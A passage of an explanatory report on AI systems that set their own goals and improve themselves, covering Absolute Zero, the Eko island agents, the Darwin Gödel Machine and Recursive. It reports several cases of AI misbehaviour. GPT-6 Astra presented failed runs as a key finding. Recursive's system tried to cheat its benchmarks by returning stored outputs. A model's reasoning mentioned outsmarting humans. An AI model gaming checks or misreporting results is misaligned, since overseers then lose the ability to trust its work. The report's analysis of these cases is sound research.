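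The percentages describe only the part of people's choices that the features can predict, and they come from weights that had already taken each record into account. In a stricter test, Gangloff trained on one record and predicted another, which lowered the AUROC by between 0.018 and 0.077. The larger drop is about a quarter of the signal.

Weights fitted to a single subfield did no better than weights fitted to all of them, which suggests that algebraists and probabilists, for example, value similar things. Gangloff did find small, stable differences in taste between individual mathematicians, by comparing the results they state in the introductions of ordinary research papers with the other results in the same papers.

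This agreement doesn't show that some theorems are interesting in themselves, because the people who write Mathlib, compile lists and name theorems have had much the same education. If their teachers had taught them to admire long proofs of short statements, they would choose the same theorems whether or not those theorems were interesting in themselves. Gangloff therefore calls the agreement "intersubjective", meaning that a group shares it, and looks for evidence from other communities.

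The shared weights worked well on part of Metamath, a library with a different logic and different contributors. They predicted which of its theorems are on the list of 100 famous theorems with an AUROC of 0.769, compared with 0.778 for weights fitted to Metamath itself. But that list is also one of the four used for Mathlib's "listed" record, so the result may mainly show that the same famous theorems have similar proofs in both libraries, rather than that the two communities made similar choices. For named results that don't bear a person's name, many of them elementary rules such as the commutative law, the AUROC was 0.416, which is worse than guessing.

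Gangloff could study only groups of people doing mathematics today, which leaves out scientists who use mathematics for other purposes. An agent that followed these weights would follow the taste of pure mathematicians.

The weights are also least useful for inventing definitions, as AM and FERMAT try to do. For definitions, the features available in advance had an AUROC of 0.609 and the language model 0.549, while later use reached 0.677. Mathematicians seem to value a definition for the theorems it makes possible, which don't exist yet when someone proposes it. Gangloff suggests that an agent could keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by what it leads to.

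Choosing between versions of the same theorem is difficult too. A language model wrote dull variants of 1,467 chosen results, such as special cases and weaker versions. The text surrounding a theorem often leads up to the real result. Without features that drew on this text, the remaining features ranked the original first in 33% of cases, compared with 21% for guessing. This small advantage mostly disappeared on types of variant not used to fit the weights.

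### Solving problems and posing them

By late 2026, AI systems were far better at solving problems than these attempts to choose them might suggest. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls them superhuman at finding solutions to open problems, and counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about a function closely tied to the prime numbers. *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI released 722 papers by one of its models on 372 longstanding problems. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of them and revised 14.

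People had posed these problems. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859. djbinder's ranking depends on how often papers mention a problem, so it reflects what mathematicians already found interesting. Someone may also have to work out what a problem means. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, some of them ambiguous, and Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects them, decided on the most sensible version of each.

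Measurements of progress rely on the same human choices. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), from the evaluation group METR, tracks how fast mathematicians and AI systems solve problems from existing lists, such as David Hilbert's, because the value of other new work is hard to quantify. According to its *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI asked mathematicians how significant each problem was in a set of open problems meant to test AI.

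A program can produce unlimited open problems, but most aren't worth anyone's time. Tao (2026), a mathematician who has written about good problems running low, gives the example of computing the $10^{10^{10}}$th digit of pi. Tao compares good problems to drinking water, which a country can run short of even when it is surrounded by ocean. The same difficulty arises with Zhang and colleagues' cutlery-arranging agent.

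Solving a hard problem involves posing smaller ones. A model working on the Riemann hypothesis has to decide which intermediate statements to try, but it can judge them by whether they help with the proof. Without a larger problem to solve, a model needs another way to choose questions.

Programs have occasionally posed questions that people took up. AM singled out numbers with unusually many divisors, which led Lenat to study them, although the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had done so decades earlier. Graffiti, a program that Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote in the 1980s, proposed inequalities about networks of points and links. In 1988 Fan Chung proved one of them, that in any connected network the average number of steps between two points is at most the size of the largest set of points with no direct links among them. In a chain of four points, the average is 1.67 and the largest such set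 has two points. These cases show that a program can pose a worthwhile question, but not that it can do so without human standards of interest, because Lenat and Fajtlowicz wrote the rules their programs used to choose conjectures.

Tests of wider research work also suggest that current models are weaker at judging what matters than at carrying out a set task. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and had trouble picking out the key findings.

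*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example from an earlier round. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. This was partly a simple setup mistake, and the tasks did not involve pure mathematics, but it also helps to explain how a language model can rank theorems fairly well and still struggle with research. The theorems Gangloff showed to the judge were already correct, complete and good enough for somebody to put in a library, whereas GPT-6 Astra had to decide which of its own results were findings at all.

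## Absolute Zero and Eko: language models that choose their own tasks

People posed nearly all the mathematical problems that AI systems have solved. Absolute Zero and Eko are two attempts to let a language model choose its own tasks. Absolute Zero is a training method in which a model makes up programming problems, solves them and receives rewards for both. Eko is an agent that receives no reward. Its designers put it on a simulated island, give it no tasks and record what it does.

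### PowerPlay

The idea of a program that sets its own problems is older than large language models. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, described one modelled on the way babies play. PowerPlay searches for a new problem and a change to its solver at the same time, and accepts the first pair for which it can show three things:

- The current solver can't solve the new problem.
- The changed solver can.
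- The changed solver can still solve every problem accepted earlier.

It then repeats the search with the changed solver. It takes the first pair that passes, so it favours problems that are quick to find, solve and check. Suppose the solver can only copy words. Copying a longer word is not a new problem, because the solver can already do it. Giving a word's first letter is new and needs only a small change to the solver. Translating the word into French is also new, but the search would find many easier problems first.

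Schmidhuber expects the easy problems to run out and new ones to become harder to find, because a solver of limited size has to reuse its parts, and each reusable part solves many problems at once. *First Experiments with POWERPLAY* (Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2012) reports that a neural network trained this way often reused parts of earlier solutions.

Schmidhuber also concedes that a search for easy problems may delay work on hard problems that would be worth more. Practice on self-made problems may not help with the problems people care about, and could even slow learning on them. People define which problems and solvers the search can consider, and Schmidhuber notes that these choices determine what PowerPlay does.

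### How Absolute Zero works

AI developers often train language models to reason by collecting problems with known answers and rewarding correct solutions. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead had a single model propose the problems and solve them.

Every problem concerns a program, an input and the program's output for that input. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds 1.

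| Type of problem | What the solver sees | What it has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input 3 | The output, 7 |
| Abduction | The program and the output 7 | An input that gives 7 |
| Induction | Pairs such as 3 → 7 and 5 → 11, with a short description | A program that also fits other, hidden pairs |

Training repeats four steps:

1. The model sees some of its own earlier problems and proposes a different one of a given type. (For induction, it takes a program it wrote earlier and makes up new inputs and a description.)
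2. A program executor runs the code in the programming language Python. The system discards the problem if the code crashes, uses a banned package or gives different outputs on two runs.
3. The model tries to solve the problem several times, and the executor checks its answers.
4. The model receives a reward of 1 for each correct answer, and a separate reward for the problem it proposed.

If $\bar r$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for proposing the problem is

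$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at each problem:

| Correct attempts | $\bar r$ | Reward for the proposer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues' formula gives the highest reward to the hardest problem that the model solves at least once, although they write that problems of moderate difficulty receive the highest reward.

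The reward is meant to measure how much the model could learn from a problem, but it only measures how often the model succeeds now. Suppose the model writes a program that scrambles a long number in a way the model can't follow, then prints "odd" or "even". The program prints the same output on every run, so the problem passes the checks. The model can only guess the output, so it succeeds about half the time and the problem earns a reward of about 0.5, although guessing teaches the model nothing. The corridor robot's coin television causes the same trouble for an agent that seeks surprise.

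### What the training achieved

Zhao and colleagues tested their models on three sets of programming tasks and six sets of maths problems. The table shows average scores for two seven-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, a language model from Alibaba.

| Starting model | Problems used in training | Programming | Maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding version | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
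| Coding version | Its own | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Coding version | 22,000 collected coding problems | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| General version | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| General version | Its own | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| General version | 57,000 collected maths problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

The coding version scored 1.8 points higher than the model in the last row, the best earlier model of this size trained without worked solutions. But the two models had different starting points. When both methods started from the general version, training on 57,000 collected maths problems worked better than Absolute Zero. More surprisingly, both versions gained more than ten points in maths after practising only on programs.

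The gains depended heavily on the starting model. The coding version with 14 billion parameters gained 13.2 points, and the one with 3 billion gained 5.7. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from collected problems.

Learning to propose better problems contributed surprisingly little. When Zhao and colleagues trained the general version only to solve problems, and prompted it to propose them, its average still rose from 39.8 to 45.4. Training it to propose problems as well raised the average to 46.8, adding a fifth of the total gain. Removing the examples of earlier problems had a larger effect, lowering the average from 46.8 to 43.8.

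Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, examined whether the training gave models new abilities or made them more reliable at what they could already do. The trained models did better than the original ones when both had only a few attempts at each problem. When both had many attempts, the original models did better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

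Suppose a model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After training, it solves A on 90% and never solves B. Its average success on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But with 200 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, and the trained one would solve only A.

Chae and colleagues also argue that the method can't take a model beyond solutions the original could have produced, because training can only reward answers that come up. This limit is looser than it sounds, because a language model gives almost any answer some tiny probability. In practice, the limit depends on which answers turn up in a reasonable number of attempts, and training can change that. Chae and colleagues tested only models with three and seven billion parameters.

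### Narrowing and collapse

Researchers soon built variations on this method. *R-Zero* proposes maths questions instead of programs. It has no executor to check the answers, so it relies on how far the solver's own answers agree. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), Agent0 adds tool use, and SPADE keeps a store of past environments to guide new ones.

Proposers often stop producing usefully different problems. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that R-Zero's proposer stagnates early in training, around the time the solver's progress levels off. Measures that compare the wording of problems miss this, because a question about two trains and one about two cyclists may share few words but need the same calculation. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls the effect a "diversity illusion". A proposer can also return to kinds of problem it used several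 rounds before.

*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) attributes the narrowing to proposers' tendency to generate tidy, familiar tasks like those in their pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Several remedies add more human material. *Tool-R0* (2026) found that asking generally for varied tasks produced only a few patterns, so its users supply a weighted list of subjects and other requirements. SPICE bases its questions on passages from a collection of documents, according to *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026).

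Training can also fail. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict what programs print. They compared several rewards, with and without the filter that discards programs that crash or give inconsistent outputs. Accuracy rose from about 14% to 67–71% with the filter, but without it fell below 1% under every reward they tried.

One of those rewards scored the solver's attempts by how well they agreed with each other. If all 16 attempts give the same wrong answer, all 16 earn full marks, so without the filter the model learned to agree on wrong answers. With the filter, even this reward led to 67% accuracy. In these experiments, therefore, the executor mattered more for deciding which problems to admit than for marking the answers.

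Pu and colleagues found that the filter wasn't essential when they repeated the test in a small invented language in which every program has exactly one output. Without it, models rewarded for correct answers stayed near their starting accuracy instead of collapsing. But they also report that even with the filter, learning eventually reaches a ceiling, because the proposer can generate only so many new problems.

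### What people fixed in Absolute Zero

The "zero" in the name refers to the absence of human-supplied problems after pretraining. Zhao and colleagues did supply one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, but say the model could have started without it. People wrote much of the text and code the model was pretrained on. The researchers also chose Python, the ban on random programs, the reward formula, the instruction to propose something different and the benchmarks.

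Absolute Zero also fixes the three types of problem, so the designers still specify tasks such as "find the missing part of this program". The model supplies the individual examples. It can choose to write a program about the area of a triangle, but not to practise making programs easier to read, because the executor can't score readability.

Training is also harder to supervise when people no longer choose the problems. While training Llama, Zhao and colleagues found several worrying passages in its reasoning, including one about outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Such passages are weak evidence about what a model would do, but Zhao and colleagues conclude that the method still needs oversight. Schmidhuber had already warned in 2011 against letting a general version of PowerPlay loose on the internet.

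### Thirteen agents on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues at MIT gave an agent neither problems nor a reward. They built the agent, Eko, by connecting Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to a body on a simulated island. In the main runs it used the model Claude Opus 4.7. The island has twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and platforms of various heights, the highest called the Spire. Eko receives a text description of every object and can walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw things.

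Thirteen copies of Eko each spent 30 hours on the island. The opening message was "Begin", and whenever an agent stopped, an automatic message prompted it to continue doing whatever it wanted. Every hour, the experimenters restored the island and cleared the agent's conversation, but kept the files where it recorded what it had done and learned. They had found that agents became less active and fell into idle loops after a few hours, and the resets helped keep them active.

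The agents stacked towers, climbed, tested how the island worked and laid out patterns on the ground. One spelled its name in cubes, used the ring as a basketball hoop and bowled with the rock. Another drew a different figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions, including a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat. A third surrounded a monument with cubes and challenged itself to hop between them without touching the ground.

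The agents also revised their own goals. One declared 50 cycles of juggling a record, then found that all 50 had taken 2.4 seconds, less time than a single throw needs to come down. It withdrew the record and tried again under stricter rules. Some agents paused, answering each request to continue with a single full stop.

The researchers argue that this behaviour has four signs of play: self-made rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and goals that the agent pursues for their own sake and readily changes. They leave open whether Eko enjoys anything.

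### What the agents learned

Afterwards, the experimenters gave each agent an hour to pursue each of four goals and compared the results with those of 13 identical agents that had never been on the island.

| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build many five-block towers | 8 of 13 agents built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
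| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing a platform | 10 of 13 succeeded | Fewer than half succeeded |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar | Similar |

The model's weights did not change, so the experienced agents' advantage must have come from their memory files. Their advantage shows that time on the island helped, but not that free activity is a good way to spend it. A comparison with agents that had spent 30 hours doing set exercises, or following instructions to find out how everything worked, would test that. The researchers also chose the four goals, and one depended on something they had hidden for the agents to find. Throwing the rock hard enough creates new cubes, and without them an agent can build only two five-block towers.

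To test what the notes contributed, the experimenters deleted every mention of one piece of knowledge from an agent's files and ran the edited and unedited versions five times on each goal. They did this with three agents:

- Without its notes on making cubes with the rock, one agent built two towers on average instead of six. Its results on the other goals did not change.
- Another agent had wrongly noted that it should stack blocks by throwing them, because placing them was unreliable. It built taller towers once the note was gone.
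- A third agent lost its notes on jumping before a throw. It then took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire. But it put more objects there when that was the goal, probably because it went back to placing them by hand.

Notes could therefore preserve mistakes as well as skills. The agent that drew 25 figures had noted as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and told itself not to waste time on it. It never reached a raised platform, although other agents did by jumping.

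A cube thrown straight up from the ground at full speed can't reach the top of the Spire. At least six agents discovered that a cube thrown during a jump also gains speed from the jump and goes much higher, a technique the designers had not known about.

The designers didn't know this because another language model, OpenAI's coding assistant Codex, had added the rule on its own when it wrote the island's code from their general description. The rule resembles ordinary physics, which was probably covered in the training text of the agents' model. One agent asked beforehand whether a block would "inherit my upward velocity". It still had to find out whether the island worked that way, so it sensibly compared a block thrown while it was falling with one thrown from the ground. The block thrown during the fall rose less.

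### The file that told Eko to be curious

In the main runs, the experimenters told each agent, in a file called SOUL.md, that it was naturally curious, got bored easily and loved exploring. This looks like a designer choosing a motive, as with a curiosity reward, but in plain English. They therefore ran five more agents without the file and with a much shorter general prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities.

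Those five agents still had the automatic request to continue and the instructions for keeping a memory. The memory instructions suggested that the agents record techniques, label uncertain claims as hypotheses and note what would confirm or refute them. This may be part of why the agents ran experiments.

Changing the model made more difference. The experimenters ran five agents with GPT-5.5 in Codex and five with Kimi K2.6 in Kimi Code, all with the curiosity file. These agents took up far fewer activities. Only one of the Codex agents reported building a tower, none of the Kimi agents reported making a pattern on the ground, and only one of the ten reported reaching the Spire. The Codex agents spent more of their time resting or working on their files.

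The coding assistant changed along with the model, so this comparison can't show which mattered more. But telling an agent that it is curious was not necessary with Claude Opus 4.7 and not enough with the other two models.

### Other agents without a task

Cloos and colleagues regard *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) as the earlier study closest in design to their own. Its agent also kept its memory in files, but was instructed to propose a task as one step of its procedure. The agent had no body and worked in a digital workspace, and the study described its behaviour without measuring it. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* had no task-proposing step and found, over 18 runs, that the agents' behaviour depended on the model and was not random.

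In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) found much less activity. They gave ten language models folders of records from invented public services, such as a hospital planning its staffing. The folders contained unfinished business, including pending reviews and gaps in the data. The prompts were open-ended, such as "Do what you want."

In 1,800 runs of up to 50 turns, the agents nearly always read the records, but 80.3% of runs reached the turn limit without the agent writing a file. Only 18.7% produced something or led to a self-chosen task. When the prompt asked for a summary of the files, 86.0% produced something. The same models had produced something in 16.0% of runs in a nearly empty folder, so the richer setting made little difference.

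The models again differed widely. Gemma-3-12B produced nothing in any open-ended run, Claude Sonnet 4 produced something in 32.2%, and Apertus-8B in 90.0%. But just over half of Apertus's runs ended with only generic filler.

These results don't contradict the island study. Most of the models were smaller or older than Claude Opus 4.7, and they had 50 turns instead of 30 hours. In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent said it needed an instruction but had no way to ask for one. The measure was also based on files and stated tasks, so it would have missed much of what Eko did, such as climbing a hill. Together, the studies suggest that an open prompt does not reliably make a language model set itself tasks, even when there is plenty to do.

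### Pretraining as a source of goals

Nothing on the island suggests basketball, Christmas trees or the constellation Orion, so Eko's model must have learned about them in training. Cloos and colleagues argue that the agents were not simply replaying memorised examples, because the island was new and the agents learned things about it that improved their later results. This argument is convincing about how the agents reached their goals, since they could not have memorised how to climb the Spire, but less convincing about where the goals came from, because an agent can pursue a goal it knows from training in a new environment.

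Another possible source is the training after pretraining, when developers teach models to follow instructions and to behave with a certain character. This may explain some of the differences between Claude, GPT-5.5 and Kimi, but none of these studies separates its effects from those of pretraining. Researchers could run the same model on the island before and after this later training, although a model fresh from pretraining might not manage to control the body.

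The choice of problems in Absolute Zero also depended heavily on pretraining, since a model that was only prompted to propose problems achieved four-fifths of the gain. POET's walkers, by contrast, started untrained, so its designers could trace a better gait to a particular course with stumps. Eko's experimenters could similarly trace the effect of the throwing technique by deleting it from an agent's notes, but to trace the effect of basketball they would have to retrain the model on data that left out basketball.

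## AI-generating algorithms: the proposal and the systems built on it

Absolute Zero and Eko both start from a language model that people designed and trained on human writing. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposed automating that work too. An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, would start with very little and learn how to produce general AI, which Clune roughly defines as AI at least as smart as humans.

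### Learning the parts instead of assembling them

Clune contrasts this with the "manual approach" of most researchers, who look for the building blocks of intelligence, such as memory, attention and planning, and assume that somebody will eventually combine them. Clune lists more than 50 candidates and calls the list very partial. The most ambitious systems of the time combined about six to thirteen. If 50 parts could each be included or left out, there would be about a quadrillion combinations, and a part may work well with only some of the others.

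An AI-GA would learn the parts instead. Clune divides the work into three "pillars":

1. **Architectures.** A search tries many ways of wiring a neural network and keeps those that learn best.
2. **Learning algorithms.** An outer training process gives an agent many different tasks, so that it gets better at learning new ones. If the exit is somewhere else in every maze, the agent can't memorise it and has to acquire a way of finding exits.
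3. **Environments.** A program generates the worlds, the rewards and the order in which agents meet them. POET is an early instance.

Clune considers the third pillar the least studied and probably the hardest.

The case for AI-generating algorithms rests partly on the same history as Sutton's bitter lesson, in which learned designs replaced hand-made ones in parts of machine learning. Clune expects this to happen in the rest of the field, including training environments.

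Researchers can compare two architectures or two learning algorithms on a shared task, but they can't judge which of two generated environments is better until someone decides what the environments are for.

Clune also argues that evolution, a simple process that began with the simplest replicators, has already produced the human mind, though it required an enormous amount of computation. This shows that such a process can succeed, but a single success doesn't show how likely it was, or how much it depended on conditions on Earth whose equivalents the designer of an AI-GA would have to choose.

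### Darwin completeness

POET's obstacle courses can't contain doors or chessboards, so no amount of training on them will teach an agent to open a door or play chess. *AI-GAs* therefore proposes a Darwin-complete space, which includes every learning environment. The term is modelled on "Turing complete", which describes programming languages that can express any computation.

Clune proposes a neural network that generates whatever a learner sees. In an early experiment, his group trained one to make practice images for a second network, which then had to recognise real handwritten digits. The images were unrecognisable to people, but the second network learned four times faster from them than from real digits. The experimenters chose digit recognition as the task and adjusted the generator according to how well the second network did at it.

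Darwin completeness describes what a space of environments contains, but not how to find the useful ones. Even a ten-by-ten grid in which each square is wall or floor has more than $10^{30}$ layouts, and most of them teach an agent nothing. Clune concedes that a fully expressive generator may be too hard to search, and suggests confining it to a simulator with physics like ours. That would make the agents' skills more relevant to people, but designers would again be choosing the agents' world.

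### What Clune leaves to the designers

The environment generator needs its own reward, and Clune admits he does not know what it should be. Rewarding it for producing intelligent agents would require defining and measuring intelligence, and even then the measure would be useless at the start. Clune borrows an example from Stanley and Lehman, in which someone tries to breed human intelligence from bacteria by selecting those with the highest IQ scores.

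Clune prefers an open-ended search that keeps producing new challenges and agents that can solve them, in the hope that one of those agents will eventually be a general AI. No one would have to define general AI in advance, because "we will know it when we see it", though people would still evaluate the results.

For the generator's reward, Clune tentatively suggests two conditions. Agents from earlier environments should master a new one faster than agents trained on it from scratch, and they should have something to learn there. With invented numbers, this might work as follows:

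| New environment | Practice needed by an experienced agent | Practice needed by a new agent | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven stairs | 100 runs | 400 runs | Yes |
| A flat course it has already mastered | None | 50 runs | No, there is nothing to learn |
| Guessing a random code | 400 runs | 400 runs | No, experience doesn't help |

This would exclude many arbitrary puzzles, but not all pointless tasks. For example, a trained walker would learn to touch the ground with its left foot on every seventh step faster than an untrained one, so that task meets both conditions. Clune also leaves open how to keep the generator to environments that people find interesting or that help with real problems.

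Clune also concedes that an AI-GA "is not free of building blocks". Its designers might supply the kinds of artificial neuron, the populations of agents and the rule that lets an agent move from one challenge to another. He is betting that they would need to find fewer building blocks than the manual approach requires.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will be an improvement. Nobody can prove this about changes to a real AI agent. A new testing tool, for example, might help the agent or hinder it. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu, Clune and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test of whether the change is an improvement.

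Each agent in their system is a Python program built around a language model. The model itself never changes. What the agent can edit is the program: its instructions, its tools and the steps it follows. The search starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files, and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. A high score makes an agent more likely to be picked and having many children makes it less likely, but every agent has some chance.
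2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
3. The system tests this child on ten benchmark tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Suppose the search picked agents in proportion to a weight, equal to an agent's score divided by one more than its number of children. An agent with a score of 40% and three children would have a weight of 10. One with a score of 30% and no children would have a weight of 30, so the search would pick it three times as often.

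Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench (problems in existing Python projects) and Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages).

| Test | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
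| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, using the agent from the SWE-bench run | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, using the agent from the Polyglot run | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The fall from 38.0% to 30.7% suggests that the winning agent was partly lucky on the 50 tasks used to select it. The SWE-bench score of 50.0% may also be too high, since it comes from tasks used in the search. The last four rows are better evidence because they involve a model or a benchmark that the search had not used. The agent from the SWE-bench run did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved on Polyglot.

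The changes were the kind a programmer might make. Agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to replace a single piece of text, and to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, created at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the search without each of its main features, and the full system beat both reduced versions on both benchmarks. In one version, the starting agent made all the changes, and scores rose at first and then levelled off. This plateau is the best evidence that the later agents in the full system were better at modifying agents, as well as at the benchmark. The other version had no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so one bad change made later progress harder.

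People wrote the benchmarks' tasks and the tests for passing them before the search began, so these are designer-specified tasks by this report's definition. Zhang and colleagues chose coding because an agent that modifies itself is also doing a coding task, which makes the benchmark less arbitrary than most. But an agent gets no credit for secure or readable code unless a test checks for it. Some variants in this line of work have raised their scores by gaming the measure instead of getting better at the task.

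The search is also less open-ended than its description suggests. Zhang and colleagues write of keeping agents that are "interestingly new", but no step measures novelty or interest. Agents enter the archive if they reach a pass mark, and they are chosen as parents based on their scores and how many children they have. The agents can't edit either rule. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a later version could evolve the tasks too, so that a single objective no longer limits the search.

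### Editing the procedure for improvement

Later systems have changed how the search chooses agents or let the search change more of itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A scores 40% and its descendants average 35%, while agent B scores 30% and its descendants average 45%. B is the better parent when judged by clade, even though A has the higher score itself.

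Other systems can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits this step to Gödel Agent (2025) and Hyperagents (2026). Such a system could, for example, rewrite how it decides which feature to try next. The paper calls these systems "fully open-ended", which goes too far, because a system can rewrite its whole method of improvement and still need someone to define what counts as better.

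A series of improvements counts as self-improvement only if the system also gets better at making improvements. A fixed program that raises an agent's score from 20% to 30% and then to 38% improves the agent twice but gets no better at improving agents. One way to test for self-improvement is to have the old and new agents each work on the same program and compare how much they improve it. Wen (2026) concludes in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey published in September, that some systems have become better at producing later improvements, but only in limited settings. Nobody has yet shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates. Wen names the quality of the feedback as one of the central constraints.

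### Recursive

Clune is now trying to build such systems commercially at Recursive Superintelligence (Recursive), which launched publicly in May 2026. Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce, leads the company with seven co-founders, including Clune (The Next Web, 2026). It raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to The Decoder. On its home page, Recursive predicts that the fastest path to superintelligence will be AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms, starting with the science of AI.

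Recursive published its first results on June 11. Its *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes an idea, implements it, runs an experiment, checks the result and uses it to choose the next experiment. The system follows many lines of research at once and combines the promising ones.

| Benchmark | Goal | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat Autoresearch | Lowest prediction error after five minutes of training on one chip | 0.9372 bits per byte | 0.9109 bits per byte |
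| NanoGPT Speedrun | Shortest time to train a small language model to a set level | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| SOL-ExecBench | Fastest GPU kernels (small programs that run on graphics chips), where 1 is the estimated limit of the hardware | 0.699 | 0.754 |

The first two improvements, each just under 3%, are more impressive than they sound because many people had already worked on both problems. The previous NanoChat record came from several dozen people and hundreds of their AI agents. On the GPU kernels, the system closed 18% of the remaining gap to the hardware limit.

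In another test, the system started from a much simpler NanoChat program and reduced the error from 1.059 to 0.9344, also beating the community's record. Recursive cautions that the system's underlying models may already have been trained on the community's techniques.

Recursive chose these benchmarks because they have clear measures, give quick feedback and are hard to cheat on. It describes its system as automating research "for a target objective". In *AI-GAs*, Clune called this the target-task approach. He thought it useful when a learner is already close to the goal, but unlikely to lead all the way to general AI. AI systems are much closer to general AI now than in 2019, so the approach may take them further than Clune expected. But the results show only that the system improved small models and GPU programs, not that it became better at research.

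The gains may not carry over to larger models either. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs in which 18 models worked on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun. The company says it has no strong conviction that methods from this kind of contest would scale or that anyone would use them in real training.

Brandom (2026), in *What happens when AI starts building itself?*, describes Recursive's aim as a model that finds its own weaknesses and redesigns itself without human involvement. People are still involved in the scoring. According to BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results*, a summary of the work, the system tried to cheat on all three benchmarks, for instance by returning stored outputs instead of computing new ones. Recursive responded by adding stricter automatic checks, and it revises its evaluator with help from AI and people.

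### Sakana AI

The Tokyo company Sakana AI, which developed the Darwin Gödel Machine with the University of British Columbia, has set up a laboratory for recursive self-improvement. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* describes a plan for AI agents to eventually write, test and verify the code of the models they run on. The company wants to do this with modest computation because Japan can't match the largest American and Chinese computing clusters. Schmidhuber joined as chief scientific advisor in September 2026 and will be involved in the laboratory (Sakana AI, *The Next Frontier*, 2026). The company is also starting to train its own language models and hopes to release a small one in spring 2027.

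At Sakana AI's October symposium, chief executive David Ha gave an example of what can happen when a search is free to change more of the agent (Sakana AI, 2026, edited transcript). He had once let a search design the body of a simulated walking robot as well as its neural network. When the search had to keep the body small and save energy, it produced a small robot that walked like an insect. Without those limits, it produced a huge robot with no brain that fell over towards the goal.

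Falling over met the goal Ha had specified. So a score that works for a robot with a fixed body may be too loose for one that can redesign itself, and somebody has to notice and add the missing conditions. Sakana AI reports similar trouble with its systems, including changes that passed benchmarks and then failed in use. It calls such failures the central engineering problem of self-improvement.

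### Can anyone vet what an open-ended search produces?

A company can test a spreadsheet program against a list of things it should do, but an open-ended search is valuable because it produces things that nobody thought to list. Tests are therefore most likely to be incomplete for the results that make the search worthwhile. Adrien Ecoffet, Clune and Joel Lehman wrote a 2020 paper on this tension between control and creativity. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune says that open-ended algorithms carry unique risks because they are creative, can surprise people and never stop making discoveries.

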